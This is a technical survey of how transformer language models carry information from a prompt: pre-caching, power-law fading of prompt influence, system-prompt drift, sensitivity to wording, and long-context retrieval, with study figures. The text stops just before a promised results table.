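Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the model represents them anyway. The researchers retraced the training run and estimated how much each kind of training signal had pushed the model towards representing these squares. On their scale, the 95 per cent interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing, 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, and −4.7 to 2.7 for the immediate next move. Most of what looked like preparation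 for later moves was probably a side effect of circuit sharing.

Pre-caching can still be essential. In one of their toy tasks, the first half of the text is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. The model has to mark the tokens that follow an "A" while it reads the first half, which it can't predict anyway. Two-layer myopic models never learned the task, because their training didn't reward them for marking those tokens.

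### What earlier positions add to the last one

These computations matter to the compression claim only if the last position doesn't already contain their results. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, using an eight-layer model trained on web text. They trained a network to reduce a group of vectors to one code from a fixed list. They then counted how often codes occur together to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. They divided each result by the largest in the same analysis, so the results can be compared only within an analysis.

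The most recent 16 positions were the most informative about the final-position vector, and positions further back were less informative but still held some information. Once the last position's vector at the same layer was known, the first 15 of the 16 positions added about 0.3 on the normalised scale, much less than the full block's score. The last position therefore already holds most of what these 16 positions reveal about the next token.

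The codes are coarse, so they could easily miss a single digit or name. The 0.3 figure also applies only to the next token. For later tokens, the researchers compared the computation over the whole prompt with the final-layer vectors of the tokens the model then generated. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information dropped to about a fifth by the tenth token after the first.

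It didn't drop this way when models had to find a path through a network of numbered points. On paths with two intermediate points, the prompt computation revealed more about the second point than about the first, which would fit working backwards from the goal. Each puzzle had two correct paths, and the computation carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model didn't choose as about a dead end. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. How far ahead the prompt's computation reaches depends heavily on the task.

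### How the influence of a prompt fades

The answer soon becomes part of the context, and it can grow much longer than the prompt. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how this affects the prompt's influence. The title refers to the physics result that a black hole retains almost no detail about the matter that formed it.

If two prompts lead to different answers, a later difference between the model's vectors may come from the answers. Xiang therefore placed the same human-written text after both prompts and compared the residual streams along it, in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens t since the prompt:

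difference ∝ t^(−a)

For a = 0.6, the difference at token 1,000 is about 6 per cent of the difference at token 10, since (1,000 / 10)^(−0.6) ≈ 0.06. The table shows how much this percentage depends on the exponent.

| Exponent a | Left at token 100 | Left at token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% |

Beyond the first layers, a was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. These are the averages at the last measured layer:

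| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.55 |

Training therefore makes the prompt fade faster. In Pythia-160M, this change appeared very early, between about 0.3 and 1 billion training tokens. One possible reason is that a trained model finds more relevant material in recent text. When Xiang shuffled the sentences after the prompt, the prompt's influence faded more slowly in the deeper layers of the trained models, while the untrained Pythia model showed no change. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

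The rate hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160M, a was 0.69 for two sentences that differed in one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences, although the unrelated sentences started with a larger difference. Differences between paraphrases faded a little more slowly, with a = 0.59.

The exponents describe the part of the difference that stays the same whatever text follows. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference also changes direction depending on that text, and its total size shrinks more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.52 to 0.57 in Pythia-160M. In the trained Qwen models, the fading slowed towards token 2,000. These effects make the 6 per cent figure a rough guide. By the injectivity theorem, the difference almost surely never reaches exactly zero.

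### Direct reading, relay and the theorem

The basic reason for the fading is simple. If a token spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others receives the share

P / (P + t)

A 25-token prompt gets 20 per cent of the attention at t = 100 and 2.4 per cent at t = 1,000. Xiang calls this dilution. If nothing else affected the prompt's share, the exponent would approach 1.

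Attending to the prompt itself is direct reading. From the second layer on, the prompt can also have an influence by relay. If token 50 has attended to the prompt and token 800 attends to token 50, some of the prompt's influence reaches token 800 second-hand. (A summary at a full stop inside the prompt still counts as direct reading, because the later token attends to a position in the prompt.)

In the last measured layer of untrained Pythia-160M, relay accounted for 97 per cent of the squared difference at the largest distance. It barely weakened as the text grew, which is why untrained models retain the prompt's influence for so long. Training weakened relay, and by the end its share was about half. By then the two contributions partly cancelled each other, so the rates at which each one weakens no longer explain the total.

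Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference in a model with L layers:

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t

The division by t comes from dilution, and each layer after the first can contribute another logarithmic factor through relay. C depends on the model's weights. The proof assumes that attention scores have an upper limit and that the vectors never come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Because t grows faster than the logarithmic factors, the difference goes to zero as t goes to infinity. In that limit, the two prompts lead to the same next-token probabilities given the same preceding text.

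This limit is too loose to be informative at realistic lengths. For a 12-layer model and t = 1,000, the logarithmic factor is about 18.9¹¹, or 10¹⁴. Dividing by 1,000 leaves 10¹¹, which still has to be multiplied by P and C. The proof also has to allow for very uneven attention. In early layers of trained Pythia-160M, the highest and lowest attention scores for a token typically differ by 17 or more, so one position can receive e¹⁷, or about 24 million, times the weight of another. Dilution might then not overcome the attention to a 25-token prompt until some 600 million tokens had followed it. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore consistent with the theorem but can't be predicted from it.

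The theorem also compares prompts followed by identical text. In normal use, the prompt shapes the answer, which then carries some of the prompt's influence forward. Xiang let small models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from a few generated tokens which of two prompts had come first. The classifier eventually failed when the prompts differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. When they differed in language, it was still right 81 to 84 per cent of the time after 512 tokens (guessing would give 50 per cent), because a model that starts in French then has its own French text as context. The test used only three scenes.

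### Boosting attention to an instruction

If dilution causes the fading, giving the prompt more attention should slow it. Xiang added

s × log((q + 1) / P)

to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, where q is the current position and s sets the strength. The boost grows with the text, and at s = 1 it exactly offsets dilution under even attention. As a control, the same boost went to an equally long stretch at the start of the following text.

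The table shows results for the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160M. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

| Strength s | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | unchanged | 0.65 | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

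Boosting attention to the prompt made its influence last much longer than the control did, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. The text after the prompts was unrelated to them, which probably made the boost more harmful to prediction, since extra attention to an irrelevant prompt can only hurt.

A chatbot's system prompt appears once, at the start, and the model often follows it less closely as the conversation goes on. Xiang cites Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who found that this happens within a few rounds of dialogue and attributed it to weakening attention to the prompt.

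Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to answer only in French, and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of answers entirely in French rose from 31 per cent without a boost to 94 per cent with s = 0.5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100, but the share of its outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69. Much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, because the test forced the model to keep writing.

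A more realistic test used eight-turn conversations in which a user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in French throughout 25 of 32 conversations. Boosts of 0.1 and 0.25 raised this to 27 and 29. Constant boosts of the same average strength did about as well, at 27 and 28. A difference of four conversations could easily be chance, and even if it is real, the benefit seems to come from extra attention in general rather than from a correction that grows with the text.

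Dilution plausibly contributes to the drift away from system prompts, but Xiang measured the exponents only in small models without chat training. A model trained on long conversations may have learned to keep attending to its system prompt, so the prompt's influence could fade at a different rate. Drift may also reinforce itself, because once one reply is in English, later tokens attend to that reply as well as to the instruction.

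### Fading influence and lost access

The model can still use the prompt after its influence has faded. The prompt's keys and values are the same at token 1,000 as at token 10, and a query that closely matches one of the keys can still give it a large weight. In Xiang's tests, the text after the prompt didn't particularly require information from it.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, a set of search and tracking tests that give a model reason to use distant text. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model scored 69.9 with full attention but 14.8 when it could attend only to the last 8,000 or so. With full attention, it must therefore have used information from much further back.

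Whether a model can find a distant passage depends on how the question is worded. The models could find one that shared a word with the question, such as a code stored under a name. When the question only described the passage, they found it 95 per cent of the time at close range but only 0 to 16 per cent at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model Oskin measured showed this drop, including one with 70 billion parameters. The passage was in the cache in both cases, but the description did not produce a query that matched it.

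Average attention weights would not reveal this difference. Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B directed their attention on texts of about 2,000 tokens. About 60 per cent went to attention sinks, such as the start token, where heads place weight when they have nothing to contribute. Of the rest, just over half went to the nearest 64 tokens, and 18 per cent to content words further back. Even with a small average share, a few heads could still retrieve a distant word when it matters.

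Suppose a chatbot has slipped into English despite an instruction to answer in French. A request for the next chapter shares no words with the instruction, which competes with the rest of the conversation for attention. If the user asks "Were you told to answer in French?", the word "French" directly matches the instruction, and the model may well answer correctly. But if the application has cut the oldest messages to save space, the instruction is no longer in the cache, and the model can only guess from the French in its remaining replies.

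## What this means for sensitivity to wording

The wording of a question can determine whether a model finds an instruction thousands of tokens back, and wording also matters in prompts of a few lines. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. If the final-position vector held only the meaning of a prompt, rewording it without changing its meaning would never affect the first token of the answer.

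### How much answers change

Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure but tests something closer to everyday use, rewording factual questions and maths problems for 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1. The models always chose their most likely token, to keep chance out of the results. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 per cent with the original wording and 89.7 per cent on average across wordings.

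Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues labelled each factual answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. For up to 23 per cent of questions, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings. Some of these changes don't affect accuracy, because they are between a wrong answer and no attempt. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's label changed for 21.8 per cent of questions. GPT-3.5 got only 9.1 per cent right in the original wording and 6.8 per cent by majority vote, so at least a quarter of the changes didn't involve a correct answer.

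Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report far larger numbers because they measured the worst case. They made about 20 rewordings of each problem, some addressed to a chef or a detective, and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved every version. By this standard, Phi-4's score on GSM8K fell from 93.4 to 38.2 per cent. Across eight open models and three benchmarks, the gap between solving every version and solving at least one averaged 74.7 points. Differences this large can arise even if no single wording lowers accuracy by nearly as much. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each version would solve all 21 versions of a problem only 34 per cent of the time.

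Some changes to a prompt greatly reduce accuracy on their own. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks, labelling news items by topic and classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy in every case, by 6 to 47 points. The same change made little difference on two sets of longer exam questions.

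Results for newer models are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature and scored how novel the result was. It used six wordings of the prompt, swapping words such as "imagine" and "envision", or "creature" and "organism". Across these wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored higher than Astra with four of the wordings and lower with the other two. There were only ten responses per wording, so chance may explain part of the variation, and "organism" may suggest something different from "creature".

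In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36 and 67 per cent on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt that included worked examples. Two Claude models scored above 87 per cent on all five. With a simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 93 per cent on one task.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the wording of the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy on questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt gave only the question, another described an expert and prescribed a method, and a third asked for only a letter. Over 1,037 questions, the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 varied by 0.2 points. Both scored about 98 per cent, which left little room to vary, but a 7-billion-parameter model that scored about 57 per cent varied by only 1.3 points. All of Ku's models reason at length before answering, which may make the exact wording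 less important. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found that rewording 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object did not reliably shift the choices of four models.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Part of the measured sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates, or fixed texts with a slot for the question. One common automatic marking method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

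When the options are single letters, the automatic method computes their probabilities from the final-position vector at the end of the prompt. If a template leads the model to write "The answer is B", the next token is "The", and the letters share very little of the probability. Switching to such a template changes the vector and may change the score, even if the model still answers B.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar problem in their test. They asked five models to reason step by step, but their program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the output or the start of its last line. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 80 to 14 per cent. When they extracted the letter from the same reasoning with two better methods, accuracy rose to 76 and 81 per cent.

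Scoring doesn't explain all of the sensitivity, however. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73 per cent of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, which they consider high. For the other 27 per cent, whether the model was right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this was true of 48 per cent. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, because a new template fixes about as many answers as it breaks.

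Using a language model as a judge adds uncertainty. After Thakur and colleagues changed the models that wrote, checked and marked their rewordings, the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 46 per cent to between 34 and 36 per cent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts and found no feature of the wording, such as length or sentence structure, that reliably explained how well different judges agreed.

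### Different vectors can give the same answer

The injectivity theorem implies that different prompts almost surely produce different final-position vectors, so we should expect some difference in the output. That difference may be tiny, and a difference between two vectors affects the next token only if it changes the token scores. The theorem applies equally to models that are sensitive to wording and to models that are not, so it does not by itself explain prompt sensitivity.

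Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers and its vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no". The unembedding's row for "yes" is (1, 0) and its row for "no" is (−1, 0), so the score for "yes" is the vector's first number and the score for "no" is its negative. To keep the example simple, the model doesn't rescale its vectors. Here are four final-position vectors:

| Vector | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
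|---|---|---|---|
| P = (2, 10) | 2 | −2 | 98.2% |
| Q = (2.1, −10) | 2.1 | −2.1 | 98.5% |
| R = (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 55.0% |
| S = (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 45.0% |

P and Q are 20 apart, but both make "yes" almost certain. The most likely token changes from "yes" to "no" between R and S, which are only 0.2 apart.

A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has numbers, so almost any change to the vector changes at least one score. But if a change raises all scores equally, the probabilities after softmax stay the same. Other changes may mainly affect tokens that the model would almost never choose.

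R and S also suggest how a trivial rewording can have a large effect. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight change in the vector can change which one the model picks, and all later vectors then depend on that token. If a rewording had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing each token choice in a 200-token answer, it would change at least one in 63 per cent of answers, though often only the phrasing would differ. Near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because Thakur and colleagues report that rewording also broke answers that a model had been confident about.

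### An explanation based on distance

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain the effect mathematically. They treat the log probability of a chosen token, normally the correct answer option, as a function of the vector h at some layer. For two prompts with the same meaning and vectors h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with a straight slope:

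log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ gradient at h₀ · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient lists how quickly the log probability changes with each number in the vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so approximately

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side, the upper bound, were close to zero, both prompts would give the token nearly the same probability.

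Liu and Chu measured both factors using 12 templates from earlier work and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. One template contains only the question, the options and "Answer:", while another begins "You are a very helpful AI assistant". They tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all with at most 4 billion parameters.

Liu and Chu also trained an image classifier, ResNet-101, for comparison. Pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of its layers, whereas prompts with the same meaning moved apart in the language models. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the prompts' vectors grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound increased, and it trended upward in all 11 models. Liu and Chu conclude that language models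 don't cluster prompts by meaning, which makes it hard for them to give the same output when a prompt is reworded.

They also compared the average bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often two templates disagree on whether a model answers correctly. Within each family, models with higher bounds tended to have higher scores, but each family had only two or three models.

Typing errors usually moved the vector most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to typing errors splitting words into different tokens. In the main text, they report that reordering the template moved the vector more than replacing a word in it, but in an appendix they report the opposite for every model.

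In an appendix, they used activation patching to test whether the difference between the vectors causes the difference in output. They replaced one prompt's vector at a chosen layer with the vector from a prompt of the same meaning, and compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge:

| Where they replaced the vector | Remaining change in log probability | As a ratio of probabilities |
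|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway up | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The replacement reduced the gap in all 11 models, and more so in higher layers.

### Problems with the explanation

A large bound doesn't imply a large change. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient of the log probability of "yes" at P is (0.036, 0), so the bound for the move from P to Q is 0.036 × 20 = 0.72, but the actual change is only 0.003. For the move from R to S, the bound is smaller, at 0.18, but the actual change is much larger, at 0.20.

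The second change exceeds its bound because the Taylor expansion ignores the function's curvature. The resulting error could be much larger for vectors that are 70 apart, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce some errors.

The bound also ignores the angle between the gradient and the change in the vector. To first order, the actual effect is the bound multiplied by the cosine of that angle. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically around 1/64 in size. Changes in wording don't move the vector in random directions, but most of the distance between two vectors could still have little effect on the token in question.

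Another problem is that the bound may fail in the lower layers. Liu and Chu don't specify which positions they replaced, but it was presumably only the last one, since replacing the vectors at every position would have closed the gap completely. Two templates that both end in "Answer:" start with the same token embedding at that position. If Liu and Chu also measured distances there, the bound is close to zero in the early layers even though the outputs differ. Some of the growth in distance would then come from the prompt's content reaching the last position, which must happen in any model that uses its prompt.

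Vectors in the residual stream also tend to get longer with depth, which increases the distances between them even if the angles stay the same. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 10 degrees are 1.7 apart, while two of length 400 at the same angle are 70 apart. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances, but they didn't do this for the language models or correct for length in any appendix. The contrast between the two kinds of network may therefore be partly due to how the distances were measured.

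This affects the bound less than the distance. Because the model rescales the last layer's vector before the unembedding, doubling the length of all such vectors would double the distances but halve the gradients. An appendix shows something similar in some GPT-2 and Pythia models, where the distance suddenly drops at certain layers while the gradient jumps.

The comparison with images is also imperfect because every picture of a cat should get the same label, while prompts with the same meaning can call for different next tokens. A letter is likely after "Answer:", but a new line may be more likely after a template that ends with the last answer option, especially in models without chat training such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Moving the vectors for these two prompts apart can therefore help a model predict text well.

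The same issue affects another of Liu and Chu's findings. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in the next token's score between the template and the question. The template accounted for more of it in all models except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But a template can raise an option's score without increasing its lead over the other options. For example, if a template raises the scores of options A, B, C and D from 3, 5, 2 and 1 to 7, 9, 6 and 5, B still leads A by 2. In an appendix, they report that the log probability of a wrong option changed by about as much as that of the correct one. We would expect this if templates mostly moved all the letters' scores together, although the appendix gives only the size of the changes and not their direction.

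A template's effect can also depend on the question. Sadrieh (2026) found in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that this interaction accounted for 54 per cent of the variability in results for individual examples, averaged over tasks. A single template was rarely the best or worst for all examples. Liu and Chu report no interaction term, so their division between template and question may miss much of the sensitivity users experience.

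The replacement test is good evidence that the difference between the vectors affects the output, but it doesn't show that the distance matters more than the direction. At the last layer, replacing the vector would remove the gap completely in any Transformer, because the next-token probabilities depend only on that vector. A more specific test would remove only the part of the difference that doesn't affect the scores. If sensitivity stayed the same, distance alone couldn't be the cause. The gap that remains after a replacement three quarters of the way through the layers probably comes from the other positions, which the last position can still attend to in the upper layers.

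It is also unclear how far results from models of up to 4 billion parameters apply to larger ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no consistent relationship between size and sensitivity in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh cites a study of Llama 2's chat models in which the variation across prompts was slightly greater at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. These studies measure sensitivity in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

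### Wording and format inside the model

The residual stream carries information about wording as well as meaning. Sarfati and colleagues could distinguish novels using single last-token vectors, and part of what they detected was probably style. Sadrieh cites Aissi and colleagues (2025), who found that models' internal vectors group prompts by shared words more than by meaning. Liu and Chu cite Wu and Varshney (2025), who found that models group prompts by task. These findings are compatible, because a vector with thousands of numbers can represent words, format and task in different directions.

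Qin and colleagues looked at how a change of template affects the way a model uses the words of a question. They split the score of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the joint contribution of the two words is

score with both − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

with all other words masked. They then made small changes to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When this changed the model's answer, about half of the important contributions switched between supporting the correct answer and opposing it. In their example cases where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the important contributions still reversed or changed considerably in size. These changes must have largely cancelled out. The method depends on sentences with words masked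 out, which models rarely encounter, so some of the instability may come from the masking.

Training can reduce sensitivity to wording without making different prompts produce identical vectors. Sadrieh fine-tuned four models on several wordings of each task and found that, for 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two wordings would have moved the parameter in opposite directions. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation across wordings for individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

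Sadrieh also tested CoIN, an existing method that trains a model to bring the vectors of prompts with the same meaning closer together. It did not reliably reduce the variation, although it should have helped considerably if distance were the main cause of prompt sensitivity. Sadrieh attributes this to the training not transferring to the test data, so closer vectors might still help if they stayed close on new prompts.

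## What this means for the use of long contexts

A model's answer to a long prompt can depend on where the relevant passage is, as well as on how the user words the question. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long context better than information in the middle. The models they tested are long out of date, but the pattern persists. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle.

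When a model answers incorrectly despite having the relevant passage in a long prompt, it may have failed to retrieve the passage, so that attention brought little of it to the last position, or it may have retrieved the passage and then failed to use it. Experiments give evidence against the explanation that the final-position vector is too small for a long text. If the vector were full, adding text should always make performance worse, and removing the competing text should solve the problem, but neither prediction holds.

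### Locating an item without reporting it

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, compared how well a model locates an item with how well it answers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on two tasks from Liu and colleagues. In one, the prompt lists 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to give the value for one key. In the other, the prompt contains 30 documents, only one of which answers the question.

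1. They placed the relevant item at one of eleven positions, spaced from the start of the list to its end.
2. They ran the model and saved the vector at the prompt's last token from every layer.
3. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell from this vector which of the eleven positions held the item. They used 110,000 prompts per task.
4. They compared the best layer's probe with the model's own answers.

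The best probe was more accurate than the model at every position in both tasks. For the identifiers, the probe on at least one layer was almost perfect, even when the model gave the wrong value or wrote that the key was missing.

Items in the middle of the prompt took more layers to locate. Lu and colleagues also tested prompts with 35 to 50 documents and found that the later the layer at which the probe's accuracy peaked, the less often the model answered correctly. This would fit the two-step recall failures that Tirosh and colleagues cite, in which a result arrives too late for the remaining layers to use it. But this is only a correlation, and documents in the middle may be both slow to locate and hard to use without one causing the other.

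The comparison also favours the probe, because a random guess among eleven positions is right 9 per cent of the time, while a random 128-bit identifier is practically impossible to guess. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode where a document is and still fail to use it to answer correctly.

Their results fit a pointer to the evidence better than a stored copy of the text. These are the amounts of information involved in the identifier task:

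| What the vector would have to contain | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of eleven positions holds the item | 3.5 |
| Which of 100 pairs is the right one | 6.6 |
| The value itself | 128 |
| All 100 pairs | 25,600 |

The full list is about five times what Kuratov and colleagues could fit into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, even after thousands of rounds of optimisation, so an ordinary forward pass is very unlikely to store the list in one. A single value would fit, but the model doesn't need to store that either, because it can read from the cache for each token of the value.

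The word "pointer" may still suggest too much, because Lu and colleagues did not show that the model causally uses the location information. They could decode it, but they didn't alter it to see whether the answer changed. Every document in the task has a number in its heading, so attention to the right document could bring that number along without later layers using it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) is similarly cautious about vision-language models. Its probes on the final prompt token could identify which items belonged to the correct solution, but the paper does not treat this as evidence that the model had solved the task.

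### Heads that copy from the prompt

How a model gets from a location to the words themselves is better understood. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a small share of attention heads, which they call retrieval heads, copy text from the prompt into the answer.

To find them, they hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park to anyone spending a sunny day in San Francisco. They then asked the model about it. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its largest attention weight to a token in the needle and the model writes that same token next. The score is

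retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1.

Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 per cent, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads off, a model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads off, it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as going to the beach.

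Models sometimes failed to retrieve the right information even with all their heads intact, and what the retrieval heads attended to differed with the type of error. When the model gave irrelevant details from the text, the retrieval heads attended to the wrong sentences. When it made up an answer, they mostly attended to the first token, which often serves as an attention sink.

Retrieval heads run again at each token of the answer, so the vector at the end of the prompt only has to direct them to the right place. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the original score detects only word-for-word copying. That score may miss heads that retrieve information by meaning, so the figure of 3 to 6 per cent is probably too low for retrieval in general.

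### What current models can do with long texts

Finding one sentence in a long text is now easy for leading models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a set of search and tracking tests, as largely saturated for them. Context windows have also grown. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a million-token window for that model, which is newer than every model in the tests below.

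Models still struggle with other uses of a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes recall from state tracking, where the model has to apply a long series of changes, and pattern learning, where it has to infer a tendency from many observations. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models had nearly perfect recall, but they often did no better than simple baselines such as random guessing when they had to follow balls under swapped cups, count coins moving between piles or track orders in a market. Some models' scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80 per cent as the texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

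A shortage of space can hardly explain the failures in state tracking. The model only needs to know which cups hold the balls, and this takes no more bits after 10,000 swaps than after ten. But the number of updates grows with each swap, and missing one can ruin the result. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it probably can't work through thousands of dependent updates in one pass. It can write out each update instead, but a Qwen3.5 model that did so reached its token limit around the 817th swap.

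*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) also found failures that length alone can't explain. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several leading models did well on the basic versions, but performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

Recall isn't perfect in the longest contexts either. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of 26 models over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and again over all lengths up to a million. Their retrieval test hides eight needles rather than one.

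| Model and ability | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.2, question answering | 74.9 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, retrieval | 85.0 | 49.7 |

In tasks that require learning from examples, the same two models still averaged about 98 over the full range. These tasks may be easier because the examples repeat the same information, so a model can miss some of them and still do well. The low retrieval scores may partly reflect missing text, because the test cuts out the middle of any text longer than a model's window.

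### When length hurts even though the model can recite the passage

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short problems that models could solve. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly at the full length, about as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent. When it had to add three of 50 listed variables, its accuracy dropped by 59 points from a baseline of 96 per cent within about 7,000 tokens, while exact recitation dropped by only 8 points.

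Replacing the essays with spaces reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly repeated that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, concluded that x2 was 100, and then wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

The researchers then blocked all attention to the inserted tokens. The model could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the two remained far apart. The table gives accuracy by the number of blocked tokens between them.

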